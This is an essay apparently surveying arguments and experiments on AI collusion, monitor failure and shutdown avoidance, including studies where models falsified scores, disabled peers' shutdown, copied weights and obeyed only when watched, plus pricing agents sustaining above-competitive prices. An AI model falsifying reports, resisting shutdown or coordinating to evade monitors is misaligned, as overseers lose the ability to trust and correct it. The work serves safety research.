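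Systems might instead inspect one another's code to verify promises that people would have to take on trust. They could then build a joint successor whose goals were a weighted mix of their own and give it everything they controlled, which would settle in advance how the world would be divided. At present, a model consists largely of billions of numbers set by training, and nobody can reliably read its goals from them. The pessimists expect a superintelligence to solve that problem. Even then, each system would have to check that the code it had inspected was the code the other was running.

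Hidden messages are the least exotic way AI systems might collude. According to If Anyone Builds It, today's systems can already send each other secret messages, even when developers trained them separately. This ability isn't evidence that they want to plot, and the system receiving a message might report it. But the ability makes it harder to guarantee that systems which appear to work separately actually do.

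The case that AI systems would ally with one another is easiest to make when they are all copies of the same model. In an online discussion with Drexler, the AI safety researcher Adam Jermyn argued that copies were reasonably likely to collude and that nobody yet knew how to prevent it. Drexler, in *All of Eric Drexler's Comments + Replies*, accepts that copies might collude if each reasons as though it were deciding for all of them. He points out that copies also "collude" in a trivial sense, since they give the same answer, honest or deceptive, to the same question. He therefore thinks that, for some purposes, people should count any number of copies as a single source of information.

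Using more AI systems protects people against collusion among them only to the extent that the systems differ. If each of twenty systems has a 5% chance of informing on the others, and they decide independently, the chance that none informs is 0.95^20, or about 36%. With a hundred systems, it falls below 1%. But if the systems are all copies that always decide alike, the chance stays at 95% however many there are.

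Drexler relies heavily on such differences. He notes that defectors make large conspiracies difficult even among humans, and thinks that deliberate diversity could almost guarantee that AI systems fail to align with each other. But he also writes that his proposal divides labour by role, so large and very capable models could fill any or all of the roles. If a single model proposes the plan, criticises it and audits the result, the three systems have different instructions but the same training history. Developers have good commercial reasons to do this, because one strong general model is cheaper to build and maintain than a dozen specialists. Anthropic did something similar when it used Claude models to check Claude Code.

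### Catching the alliance or outbidding it

Drexler bases his case on conditions that make collusion easier or harder. The 2019 version listed five, and *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* adds limits on communication.

| Condition | Collusion is easier when | Collusion is harder when |
|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | There are few | There are many |
| Effect of one defector | The others can carry on | The whole scheme fails |
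| Histories and objectives | They are similar | They differ, or the objectives are opposed |
| Communication | Any system can reach any other | Information flows only through limited channels |
| Decisions | They are repeated and everyone can see them | They are one-off and mostly hidden |
| Knowledge of the situation | All the systems know the same things | Each system lacks much of the picture |

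Economists would recognize several of these conditions. For example, one-off decisions remove the future profits that hold a cartel together. Drexler combines the conditions so that an alliance has to succeed everywhere at once. If twelve different critics examine a plan and any one of them can expose it, the conspirators need all twelve to stay silent, and they may not know who the critics are or what each has seen.

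He also argues that developers would want most of these conditions anyway. Several competing proposals tend to produce a better answer than one, and varied critics catch more mistakes. Developers can use the same fixed version of a model on many separate problems without carrying over memory from earlier ones, and can give each system only the information its task requires.

This part of Drexler's argument looks weaker than it did in 2019. The agents that companies now sell often work for hours on one project, keep notes and exchange messages with other agents, because that makes them more useful. These features also make collusion easier. A developer could still isolate its monitors from the agents they watch, but the system would then be less convenient or perform worse, and many developers will be reluctant to accept that unless they are already worried about collusion.

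Yudkowsky and Soares object more broadly that adding more AI systems to an arrangement mostly makes its point of failure harder to find. The dilemma over how capable to make a monitor also remains. Even if a monitor reports a plot and people shut the plotters down, they may train another set with the same problem if they don't know how to build a trustworthy replacement.

People may also be unable to tell a true report from a false one. Karnofsky imagines an eight-year-old who asks one adult whether another is deceiving them. The first adult says yes, the second says no, and their arguments quickly become too complicated for the child to follow. He is unsure whether the child could find out the truth, but hopes the child would only have to check basic facts. For example, a monitor that reports a security flaw can demonstrate it, and an engineer can watch the demonstration without understanding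 how the monitor works. That should work for many kinds of technical sabotage, but it would help less with a claim that a research plan will go wrong in ten years.

If people can't detect an alliance, they might still win over one of its members by offering better terms. One argument against this draws on the history of powerful groups that distrust each other but combine against a weaker one. In a hypothetical case, two rival colonial powers arrive in a tribe's territory. The tribe knows the land and makes one of them a good offer of help against the other. The two powers hate each other far more than they dislike the tribe, but they talk constantly, about trade and borders as well as this territory, while the tribe gets an occasional meeting through an interpreter. Each time the powers meet, they can improve on the tribe's offer, and they eventually divide the land between them.

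This version of the alliance argument is more persuasive than the ones about decision theory and shared code, because it only requires the systems to negotiate with each other faster and in more detail than people can negotiate with them. They don't need to be loyal to each other or reason in an exotic way. But the colonial powers could meet whenever they liked, and nobody else decided what they knew about each other. A developer can control when its own systems communicate and what they know about each other, at least at first. The tribe would have had a better chance if it had handled every message between the two powers and some of the messengers had worked for it.

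### Two players or a large ensemble

Yudkowsky and Drexler argued about this in the online discussion of a version of the argument that Drexler published in 2022. Drexler complained that people were dismissing promising approaches because of vague claims about "smart entities", and asked for something closer to a theorem. Yudkowsky replied that nobody should expect a formal proof, because minds could vary so widely that some possible set of twenty superintelligences would certainly betray one another. He thought the harder question was which sets developers could produce with current training methods.

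Drexler and Jermyn disagree partly about the burden of proof. Drexler aims to refute the claim that superintelligent systems will always collude, so he needs only one workable arrangement that prevents it. He told Jermyn that examples of other arrangements that would fail don't count against him. Jermyn found this standard unhelpful, because people deciding which approaches to pursue need to know how likely each one is to work. Drexler has a good answer to anyone who calls collusion inevitable, but a developer with a particular set of systems to run needs to know how likely an approach is to prevent collusion among them.

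Yudkowsky also asked what use weaker systems that didn't collude would be if someone else built stronger ones six months later. Drexler answered that such systems could still be excellent at engineering, planning and simulated attacks, provided each task had limits on time and resources. People could use them to build strong defences before more dangerous systems arrived. On this view, people need to prevent collusion only long enough to build those defences.

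The AI safety researcher David Dalrymple, who writes as davidad, falls between these positions. *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, his plan, would use many AI systems to model the world, find out what people want and search for safe policies. In the discussion below the plan, he is convinced by Drexler that collusion can be made very unlikely, but adds that this takes careful design and a large ensemble of systems. He agrees with Yudkowsky that in a contest between just two unconstrained players, the probability of collusion approaches 1 as the players become more superintelligent.

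His example of a two-player contest is debate, a proposed safety method in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a human judge picks the winner. Their rewards are directly opposed, since one wins only if the other loses. If the two systems would collude anyway, opposed rewards are not enough by themselves to prevent it. Collusion could make sense if the systems want something other than to win debates and each has only one other party to reach an agreement with. Adding a dozen critics with different histories would mean that many more parties had to agree, though the systems might still want something other than to win.

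davidad would also give the systems jobs in which collusion has little to work with. He wants to use them to speed up search methods that guarantee a correct result whatever hints they receive. Imagine searching a huge maze for the shortest route with a program that rules out a section only after proving that no shorter route runs through it. An AI system can suggest which sections to try first. A good suggestion saves a great deal of time, while a bad one, or a conspiracy of bad ones, makes the search slower without making the answer wrong.

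The protection depends on an accurate map of the maze. For real problems, davidad's plan requires a mathematical model of the relevant parts of the world and a formal description of what counts as harm, and people have to understand both. He presented the plan's feasibility as a set of hypotheses, and in 2024 he described the draft as largely outdated by his later work. The general idea is still useful well beyond his plan, because a developer has less to fear from collusion on tasks where it can check the result itself.

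### What each side should expect from current systems

The pessimists mainly make predictions about AI that is smart enough to matter, so they can accept that many current systems will fail to collude. This makes their view hard to refute with today's evidence, but they should still expect some of the behaviours that collusion would build on to be visible already. *If Anyone Builds It* cites secret messages between models and a kind of nonsense language that AI systems develop and all seem to like. If the argument about convergent reasoning is right, more capable models should be better at predicting one another, including models from other developers, and should need less communication to coordinate. Experiments on peer-preservation bear on whether models favour one another without being told to.

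Drexler's conditions imply that collusion should be most common among a few similar systems that can talk freely and deal with each other repeatedly. It should become rarer as developers add different models, restrict communication and keep each system's decisions separate. His account can therefore explain two copies of one model covering for each other, but it would be much harder to explain a large and varied group of systems, with opposed objectives and little contact, all keeping quiet about the same plot.

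Karnofsky's proposal implies that an auditor rewarded for exposing misleading answers should report more of them than an identical model that shares the reward of the system it is auditing. If both can recognise misleading answers but report them equally often, either the reward did not change what the auditor favours or something else determines its verdicts.

Failing to find collusion is weaker evidence than finding a clear case of it. Karnofsky compares safety tests on less capable AI to studying human medicine only in mice, because the systems may lack the abilities that would make them dangerous. Models have become far more capable since he wrote that in 2022, which makes tests on them more informative, but a gap remains between current models and a superintelligence. Trends across generations of models may reveal more than a single test. Drexler's argument depends on the benefit of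 using varied systems persisting as models improve, while the argument from convergent reasoning implies that it should shrink. In davidad's view, the benefit should persist in large, well-designed groups even as it becomes harder to keep pairs of models from colluding.

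## Experiments in which AI models judge other AI models

Companies already use AI models to grade, review and approve the work of other models, so researchers can test whether these judges are fair before superintelligence exists. Most of the tests use short, invented tasks, but they can still show whether current models judge each other leniently, and whether they are more lenient toward models similar to themselves.

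### Agents that protect a colleague from shutdown

In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents routine jobs at a fictional AI company. In each job, following the instructions would lead the company to shut down another agent. Nobody asked the agents to prevent this, yet all eight models in the study sometimes disobeyed their instructions in order to protect the other agent.

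In one of the six jobs, the agent had to summarise another agent's financial results for a year and grade them from A to C. The results showed steady losses, for which the company's rules required a C, and a C meant the other agent would be shut down. In another job, the agent marked 20 of its peer's answers, which the researchers had chosen so that an honest score would fall below the pass mark. Some agents could also change the settings that controlled shutdown. Others had to clear out a server that held the peer's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Potter and colleagues looked for four kinds of misconduct: falsifying a report or score, disabling the shutdown, obeying only when people seemed to be watching, and copying the weights to another server.

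The researchers also varied the two agents' history. A company file or a memory summary described how well they had worked together, with a trust score of 9.5 out of 10 for a good peer, 5.2 for a neutral one and 2.1 for a bad one. Models protected even bad peers, but protected good ones more.

Two Google models had the most extreme rates. Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, reported that Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a good peer in 99.7% of trials and that Gemini 3 Pro copied a peer's weights in up to 97%. Neither rate is typical, because each covers one model, one kind of misconduct and a friendly peer. According to Gizmodo's *LLMs Will Protect Each Other if Threatened, Study Finds*, GLM 4.7, from the Chinese company Z.ai, mostly falsified its reports, while Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 openly refused the job more often than any other model.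 Claude told the user that shutting down its peer would be "unethical" and "harmful" and, according to Kahn, sometimes argued that the peer deserved an appeal.

An open refusal is much less dangerous than a false score, because the user knows the job wasn't done and can do it another way. Someone who receives a false score has no reason to check it. A single rate of "peer-preservation" that counted both would therefore be hard to interpret.

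Knowing of a peer also made some models more protective of themselves. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown in 31% of trials on average when it knew of a peer, and in 1% when it did not. In *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, Yang found a larger effect in a separate experiment with four models. When a peer was involved, GPT-4o's rate of self-preservation rose from 1% to 43% and Gemini 3 Flash's from 2% to 83%. But some of the models Yang tested refused openly or complied, so the behaviour is less universal than the eight-model result suggests.

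### The same test with a human colleague

In September 2026, another group of researchers repeated the core experiments on five of the eight models. Most scenarios produced results in the same direction as before, with models again protecting good peers more than bad ones. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original figures, but some of those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20.

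The replication's text reports 50 trials for each combination of model, scenario and type of peer, but a table gives 100 and attributes the 50 to the original study. The discussion also gives 50, so that number is more likely to be right. With 50 trials, a measured rate near one half has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. This sample is enough to confirm the direction of a large effect, but not its size.

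The gap on Gemini 3 Flash may be due less to chance than to a change Google made to the model after the original experiment. Potter's team told the replicators that it had rerun the model with its own setup unchanged and had also gotten results that differed from its published ones. If Google did change the model, the 99.7% rate applies to the version available early in 2026, and a company using the model today would have to measure the rate again.

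The replicators' most informative change was to replace the AI peer with a human employee who would be fired for a low score, keeping everything else the same. Across four models, they found no significant difference between the protection given to the person and to the AI agent. The small sample could have missed a modest difference, and they made the comparison only for grading, since an employee has no weights to copy. But if the models were mainly siding with AI against people, they should have protected the human employee clearly less.

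The replication also tested whether peer-preservation grows with model capability, and the results were mixed. In the Qwen3.5 family, which ranges from 2 billion to 397 billion parameters, smaller models tended to protect their peers more, though the decline with size was uneven. More reasoning before acting increased protection in Gemini 3 Flash, reduced it in GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5, and had no consistent effect in Kimi K3. If peer-preservation were a deliberate strategy that depended on careful planning, it would probably have shown up more clearly in larger models and with longer reasoning.

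Kimi K2.5, at least, did not simply misread its instructions. In 99% of the trials in which it misbehaved, its chain of thought included both an acknowledgement of the conflict with its task and a justification. However, the replicators used another AI model to classify these transcripts, and the justifications may not have caused the behaviour.

A further experiment used OLMo-3-7B, a small open model whose developer has published versions from successive stages of training. The combined rate of misconduct hardly changed across three stages (16.3%, 17.5% and 15.1%). But the rate of copying weights fell from 9.1% to 2.8%, while the rate of obeying only under observation rose from 0.7% to 5.0%. A developer that tested only for copied weights would have concluded that training was solving the problem. The experiment covered only one small model, and others may well develop differently.

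### How much the setup contributed

Some critics suspect that the experiments created the behaviour they measured, because the models may have recognised the situation as a simulation (Axios, *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders*, 2026). A model that infers it is in a story about an AI colleague facing deletion may continue the story as such stories usually go. The design makes this fairly plausible, because the agent learns about both the shutdown and its relationship with the peer during what should be a routine administrative task.

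Others object to describing the behaviour as loyalty. Peter Wallich, a researcher at the Constellation Institute, said that models are "just doing weird things". John Dickerson of Mozilla.ai found the result unsurprising because the models are trained on human writing and people tend to protect each other. Yujin Potter replied that the team had never claimed the models had a genuine motive to protect peers, and that "peer-preservation" describes an outcome.

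Potter's reply is a good answer to the complaint about motives, because an inflated score misleads the person relying on it whether the grader was loyal or role-playing. It is a weaker answer to the complaint about the setup, because a model that was role-playing might grade honestly in a setting that gave it no role.

In some earlier experiments, models had schemed to avoid their own shutdown, but Google DeepMind researchers found that this almost disappeared when the prompts stopped stressing how important the model's goal was. Dawn Song, the computer scientist who led the peer-preservation research, told Kahn that her team's prompts contained no such language. Her team also ran the weight-copying scenarios in two tools that companies use to build agents, and Gemini 3.1 Pro still frequently copied the weights, although the scenarios themselves were invented.

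Some of the generosity towards good peers in the grading tasks could also have a more innocent explanation. A peer that earned a trust score of 9.5 out of 10 in past projects is probably good at its work, so a grader might reasonably doubt a batch of results in which it fails. This doesn't explain a model disabling a shutdown or saving a peer that it knows to be uncooperative.

### Whether models favour their own family

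*Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) measured how often five models acted as if another model's welfare mattered to them. The models worked alongside other agents in seven settings. In one, an agent could give up its place in a queue for computing time so that another agent could make progress. Claude Opus 4.8 showed this kind of consideration 38% of the time across the settings, and the other four models 27–32% of the time.

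Claude and Gemini 3.1 Pro were more considerate towards models from their own family, while Grok 4.3 was less considerate towards other Groks. On average, a model's treatment of its own family and of others differed by at most 13 points, but the gap was much larger in some settings. To test what caused the bias, Cassel and colleagues switched the labels, so that Claude sometimes dealt with a GPT model labelled as Claude, or a Claude model labelled as GPT. In a procurement task, the label had a clear effect but the actual model did not. Claude gave resources to GPT-5.5 labelled as Claude 51% of the time, but to another Claude labelled as GPT-5.5 only 15% of the time.

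Claude's explanations mostly left this out. When the other agent was labelled Claude, it justified sharing as the efficient choice in 76% of sessions. When the same scenario used a different label, in 87% of sessions it justified keeping the resources by its need to focus on its own task. Each explanation would seem sensible on its own, and the favouritism appears only when the same scenario is run under both labels. An investigator would test a monitor for leniency in the same way.

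These results fall well short of collusion, since giving another model some resources is very different from hiding its sabotage. Cassel and colleagues write that nobody has established a link between the two in current models. In the study's monitoring task, the model could step in when one agent was abusing another. Claude at first seemed to favour its own model family there too, but the gap disappeared when the researchers repeated the test. When they asked models to build experiments that might be unpleasant for another AI system, the models sometimes objected or added protections, but none secretly sabotaged the research.

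### When a model reviews its own work

AI models often judge their own work in the same conversation in which they produced it. Coding agents, for example, often write a change and then review it before submitting it. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) to see whether judging their own work in this way affects their verdicts.

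In one experiment, models judged identical actions in different contexts. In the baseline, a piece of code appeared in a fresh conversation as something the user had supplied. In the other conditions, it appeared as the model's own work, which the model either wrote and rated in a single response or wrote first and rated when the user then asked. Since the code was the same, any difference in the rating had to come from how it was presented.

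One test used real programming problems for which the researchers could check whether each solution worked. They used AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well the model's ratings separated working code from broken code. AUROC is the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen working solution higher than a randomly chosen broken one, with ties counting as half. A model that guesses scores 0.5, and one that always rates the working solution higher scores 1.

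When the model rated code in a fresh conversation, the AUROC was 0.99, meaning the ratings misordered about one in a hundred pairs of working and broken code. The AUROC fell to 0.89, or about eleven pairs in a hundred, when the model rated its own code in the same response that contained it, and to 0.92 when the rating came in the next turn. The bias made the ratings less accurate mainly by raising the scores of broken code. Working code already had high ratings and gained less, so the two became harder to tell apart.

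The effect was larger in a security test. Khullar and colleagues planted instructions to make models write insecure code and kept only the cases where the models did so. In one setting, a monitor was five times as likely to approve the insecure code when it was presented as the monitor's own. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh conversation, but 0 after it had leaked the document. Shifts in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer. Letting a model reason more did not reliably reduce the effect.

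When models judged code by other models, the bias was much weaker and often vanished. Claude Sonnet 4, for instance, rated GPT-5's code with an AUROC of 0.99 even when the conversation presented the code as Claude's own. Telling a model in a fresh conversation that it had written the code typically shifted its rating by less than half a point out of 10. The bias occurs mainly when the model actually wrote the code and the conversation shows it doing so.

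In the procurement task, by contrast, Claude's behaviour depended on the label. But one experiment measured how generous a model would be to a colleague, while the other measured how good or risky it judged a piece of work to be. Cassel and colleagues also cite studies in which labels did affect grades, so it is too early to conclude that models ignore names when they judge quality.

Developers can largely avoid self-attribution bias by moving the code into a new conversation before asking for a review. A separate monitor with its own conversation already does this. But developers who let an agent review its own work may not notice the bias, because they often test monitors on fixed examples written by other models or people, where the bias is weakest. The experiments involved short tasks, so it is unclear how large the bias would be for an agent that has spent hours on a project.

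Models can also prefer their own work when they compare it with work from other sources. Khullar and colleagues cite research by Panickssery and others, who found that GPT-4 could recognise its own writing and that this ability was linked to a preference for it. Wataoka and colleagues suggested instead that models give higher scores to text they find predictable, and a model's own text is always fairly predictable to it. This would also help explain why some models prefer the work of closely related models.

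A model that prefers its own answers may be judging correctly, since a strong model's answers are often better. But using tasks with checkable answers, Chen and others found that self-preference distorts a model's judgments disproportionately when its own answer is wrong. Khullar and colleagues also cite this result. If a company has a model choose between its own draft and an employee's, the company could therefore end up with the worse one, even though nobody asked the model to favour either.

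### Different developers, same mistakes

Using a model from another developer as the checker should remove self-attribution bias and any favouritism towards a model's own family. It helps less if the two models make the same mistakes.

Suppose each of an agent's tasks contains one trap. The agent falls into 10% of the traps, and the monitor would also fail to recognise 10% of them. If the two fail independently, the monitor misses a tenth of the agent's errors, and 1% of tasks go wrong unnoticed. More generally, if the agent fails with probability p, the monitor fails with probability q and their failures have a correlation of ρ, the chance that both fail on the same task is

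pq + ρ√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q)).

If the agent falls for 10% of traps and the monitor fails to recognise 10%, the share of tasks that go wrong unnoticed is 0.01 + 0.09ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the two kinds of failure. At a correlation of 0.5, 5.5% of tasks go wrong unnoticed, so the monitor misses more than half of the agent's errors. At a correlation of 1, it misses all of them. In both cases the monitor still recognises 90% of traps and shows no bias towards the agent, but it is worst at spotting the errors that the agent actually makes.

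Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often pairs of models give the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions. They looked only at questions that both models got wrong, since two good models will agree on many right answers anyway. On one public leaderboard with 71 models, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On another, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, pairs matched 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance.

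Sharing a developer increased the overlap, but by varying amounts. On the larger leaderboard, a shared developer added about 7 percentage points and a shared basic design about 8. On the smaller one, a shared developer added only 2 points, while accuracy had a much larger effect. Two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on their errors about 13 points more often than two average models. The best available model from a rival company may therefore be less independent than one would expect from the difference in developer.

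Part of this pattern may come from the tests. The questions that strong models still get wrong are often those with one highly plausible wrong option, and if the official answer is mistaken, the best models will all be marked wrong together. Kim and colleagues also compared models' ratings of job applicants with human ratings, a task without a list of answer options, and again found that more accurate models made more similar errors. But people can reasonably disagree about applicants, so some of those "errors" may be differences of opinion.

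*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. The vote was at a disadvantage because it included weaker models. Still, at least one model gave the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, so the vote missed right answers that the group had produced.

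*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events. It compares these with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, taken from earlier research. Forecasting somewhat overstates how much models share errors, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. But surprises affect human forecasters too, and their errors are much less correlated.

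When one model grades another, the judge's own mistakes affect the verdict. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for the rest, and found that the judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own developer or family. Whenever both had made the same mistake, the judge marked it as correct. The judge also underrated models more accurate than itself, because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it had got wrong. A weak monitor that checks a stronger agent faces both problems, passing the errors they share and objecting to good work that it doesn't understand.

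Adding more judges doesn't necessarily help. In a simulation, Kim and colleagues had up to 20 firms use randomly chosen models to pick the best quarter of applicants for interview. If the firms had chosen independently and at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would have been rejected by all 20. With the models, around 20% were. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuited to the job. But applicants whom the models misjudged had far fewer second chances than 20 independent decisions would have given them. Similarly, a user who relies on 20 monitors to catch a mistake has far fewer chances of catching it than the number of monitors suggests.

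### Loyalty, caution or a common blind spot

Economic theory does not obviously explain why the models in the shutdown experiments helped the agents they graded. The supervisor in Tirole's model hides evidence in return for a favour, and the two shops keep their prices high because each expects to profit later. But an agent about to lose its place at a fictional company had nothing to offer its grader. Something the models had learned must therefore have inclined them to protect the agent, and the possible explanations lead to different predictions.

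If the cause was loyalty to AI, models should protect AI systems more than they protect people. The replication found no sign of this, and Cassel and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Xie and others in which most models sent less money to AI partners than to human ones in trust games. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *The AI kill switch just got harder to find* that Potter's team raised the possibility of "something resembling AI solidarity". The team also suggested a general aversion to harming other agents. There is better evidence for loyalty to a particular model family, as with Claude and Gemini, but only some models show it, since Grok did the reverse.

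A general aversion to harm fits more of the results. It would lead models to protect a human employee as readily as an AI agent, and it matches the reasons Claude Haiku 4.5 gave for refusing. It also fits an experiment in which Claude Opus 4.8 mostly kept to its own task while a struggling peer showed little distress, but was extremely likely to help once the distress became severe. Safety training teaches models not to harm people, and they may generalize this too broadly. However, this explanation does not account for the deception. A model acting only to avoid causing harm could have refused openly, as Claude did, but many falsified their reports instead.

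Role-play can account for the deception, because stories about loyal friends often involve a lie to the authorities. It also predicts that models will protect good peers more, which harm aversion alone doesn't. But the two explanations are hard to separate, because a model would learn both its scruples and its stories from human writing. One test would be to make the scenario less dramatic without changing the consequences, for instance by mentioning the shutdown only in passing among hundreds of routine grading tasks. If models still inflated the scores, role-play would look less likely.

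A model's preference for its own work explains why it approves code in one conversation that it rejects in another, but not why it would save a different agent, unless it regards that agent as part of itself. Shared blind spots explain even less about peer-preservation, because a grader that failed to see its peer's errors would miss them regardless of its history with that peer. Kahn also describes a chain of thought in which Gemini 3 Flash weighed accurate scores against protecting its partner.

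In ordinary monitoring, shared blind spots are probably the most common of these problems. They can occur even when no other model is under threat and the models have no special relationship, and the evidence for them covers hundreds of models and millions of answers. They also persist when a developer buys its monitor from another company. Using the same model as both monitor and monitored system makes most of these failures worse, but different models can still fail together. It is unknown whether a shared reward has a similar effect, because none of these studies compared otherwise identical judges trained on different rewards. Karnofsky's prediction that an auditor would report more if its reward depended on exposing misleading answers has not yet been tested in this way.

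Researchers who design oversight for AI plan for deliberate collusion between monitor and agent as a worst case. The failures in these experiments can look much like collusion to an observer, so Khullar and colleagues warn that a collusion-like failure is not decisive evidence that a model is scheming. A developer also can't infer from the absence of scheming that its monitor works.

Several of these failures have simple interim remedies. A grader that doesn't know that a low score leads to shutdown has no reason to inflate the score to prevent it. Hiding names stops a grader from favouring a text because of its label. This works less well when the grader can recognise its own writing, as GPT-4 could, and it doesn't help with mistakes that the author and the reviewer would both have made.

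## Experiments with rival pricing agents

A pricing agent can collude with a rival's agent and still serve its own firm, which earns more because customers pay higher prices. By contrast, a monitor that hides an agent's misconduct fails the developer who relies on it. Pricing experiments therefore test whether agents that serve their own firms will still compete. These experiments also measure collusion unusually clearly, because researchers who design the market can calculate the price that competition would produce.

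### The standard market

Most of these experiments use nearly the same market. Two firms sell similar products, and each leaves its pricing to an agent instructed to maximise that firm's profit. In each round, the agents set their prices at the same time, then see what both firms charged and how much their own firm sold. The experiments usually run for 300 to 1,000 rounds. The agents aren't told how demand responds to price, and they can't send each other messages.

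The cheaper firm attracts more customers but not all of them, and some people buy nothing if both firms are expensive. Out of 100 potential customers, a firm that charges p while its rival charges r sells to

100 × e^(4(2 − p)) / (e^(4(2 − p)) + e^(4(2 − r)) + 1).

Each unit costs the firm $1. The competitive price, at which neither firm could earn more in a single round by changing its own price, is $1.47. Each firm then sells about 47 units and makes $22.30 a round. The monopoly price, which a single owner of both firms would charge to maximise their combined profit, is $1.92. Each firm then sells about 36 units but makes $33.75 a round. Researchers often report the profit gain, which places the agents' profit on a linear scale where competitive profit is 0 and monopoly profit is 1.

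Calvano and three other economists made this market a standard test in 2020, using a much simpler kind of program called Q-learning. A Q-learning program keeps a table of how much profit it expects from each price in each situation. It starts by trying prices more or less at random and updates the table as profits come in. Pairs of these programs learned to hold prices above the competitive level. When one cut its price, the other lowered its price too, and prices returned to their earlier level over several rounds. Dou, Goldstein and Ji later found a similar pattern in simulated financial trading, where speculators' Q-learning programs sustained profits above the competitive level.

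Q-learning is unlikely to cause collusion in real shops, because it needs very long and costly training. Other simple learning programs often don't collude at all. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) paired seven of them in every combination, in a harsher market where the cheapest seller wins every customer. After ten million rounds, 25 of the 28 pairings had reached roughly the competitive price.

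### Language models in the same market

A language model needs no such training because it has already learned a good deal about business. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put OpenAI's GPT-4 into the Calvano market. Before each decision, the agent received up to 100 rounds of price and sales history and its own notes from the previous round. Its instructions did not mention collusion or retaliation, and it was not told that its rival was a computer or a copy of the same model.

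Fish and colleagues compared two sets of instructions that differed by a few lines. They told some agents to avoid actions that would undermine profitability. They encouraged others to try risky or aggressive options and reminded them that charging less than a competitor usually means selling more. They ran 21 pairs of agents with each wording, for 300 rounds per pair.

Agents reminded that a lower price would sell more set prices averaging $1.69 over the last 50 rounds, about 15% above the competitive level. Agents given the other wording charged substantially more, sometimes above the monopoly price, and their firms' combined profits came close to the monopoly maximum. The reminder added no new information, since agents given the other wording said yes all 20 times the researchers asked whether a lower price would sell more.

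Wording had an even larger effect in an auction where two agents repeatedly bid for an item that was worth the same to both. Agents reminded that lower bids mean higher profits kept an average of 11.5% of the item's value as profit, while those reminded that higher bids win more often kept 0.6%. A firm could easily choose either reminder without thinking about collusion.

In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the test with a newer model, GPT-5.2, using the wording that had led to higher prices, and found the same behaviour. The average price was $1.79, or 22% above the competitive level, and the profit gain was about 0.43. Asking a model about its intentions is no safeguard. When someone asked GPT-4 in an ordinary chat whether it would lead a seller into collusion, it said no, because fixing prices with competitors is considered illegal and unethical.

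### Avoiding a price war

The agents' notes give some idea of why they kept prices high. In some notes, the agents warned against starting a price war, and they did so more often with the wording that led to higher prices. That could be a coincidence, since a model's written reasons may have little to do with what it does. Fish and colleagues therefore rewound their simulations to an early round, replaced the agent's plan with a single sentence about avoiding a price war, and had the agent choose its price again.

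Inserting a warning about price wars into the agents' notes raised prices by about 4 cents on average, and inserting a sentence in favour of undercutting lowered them by about the same amount. The notes therefore influence prices, and concern about price wars is one cause of the high prices. But the effect is small, since even the cheaper pairs of agents charged 22 cents more than the competitive price, and only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned a price war. The agents may also have avoided price wars without writing about them, which would explain why the warning had less effect on those that already charged more.

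The retaliation was surprisingly mild. With the wording that led to higher prices, an agent whose rival had charged 10 cents less in the previous round lowered its own price by about 1 cent on average. With the other wording, it lowered its price by about a fifth of a cent. Both cuts are weak deterrents compared with the permanent return to competition that the two shops faced. The agents seem to have predicted a harsher punishment than they gave. However, these averages come from later rounds, and a sudden large cut might have provoked a stronger reaction.

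Fish and colleagues also tried telling the agents that profit now is always better than profit later. This did not noticeably change prices, and the agents wrote about price wars more often than before. Theory can explain why prices didn't change. If a rival charges the monopoly price, a firm earns the most in a single round, roughly $41, by cutting its own price to about $1.66. By the usual condition, two firms can then sustain the monopoly price with any discount factor above about 0.39, and an agent that merely prefers earlier profit is probably far more patient than that.

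### Sellers that differ

Real competitors seldom use identical agents with identical instructions. Keppo and colleagues tested whether collusion persists when the sellers differ, changing one thing at a time. Most of their agents ran on a 32-billion-parameter version of the open-source model DeepSeek-R1. In one test, the researchers told patient agents to use a discount factor of 0.95 and impatient ones to use 0. In another, one agent saw its rival's past prices while the other saw only its own results. The researchers ran each pairing ten times with DeepSeek-R1, then five times with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini.

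| Pair of sellers | Price compared with competition, DeepSeek-R1 | Price compared with competition, GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Both patient, both see rival's prices | +22% | +57% |
| One patient, one impatient | +10% | +36% |
| One sees rival's prices, one does not | +7% | +42% |
| Both impatient | About 0% | −29% |

With DeepSeek-R1, either difference removed more than half of the increase. In one typical run, the agent that couldn't see its rival's prices settled at $1.60 and stayed there when the rival tried to lead prices higher. The better-informed rival then undercut it at $1.55.

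In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, collusion looks much more fragile with DeepSeek-R1 than with GPT-5-mini. Differences between the sellers lowered prices with both models, but GPT-5-mini's mismatched pairs still charged more than DeepSeek-R1's best-matched pairs. A regulator who counted on ordinary variety among firms to prevent collusion would be relying on an effect that already looks weaker in a second model.

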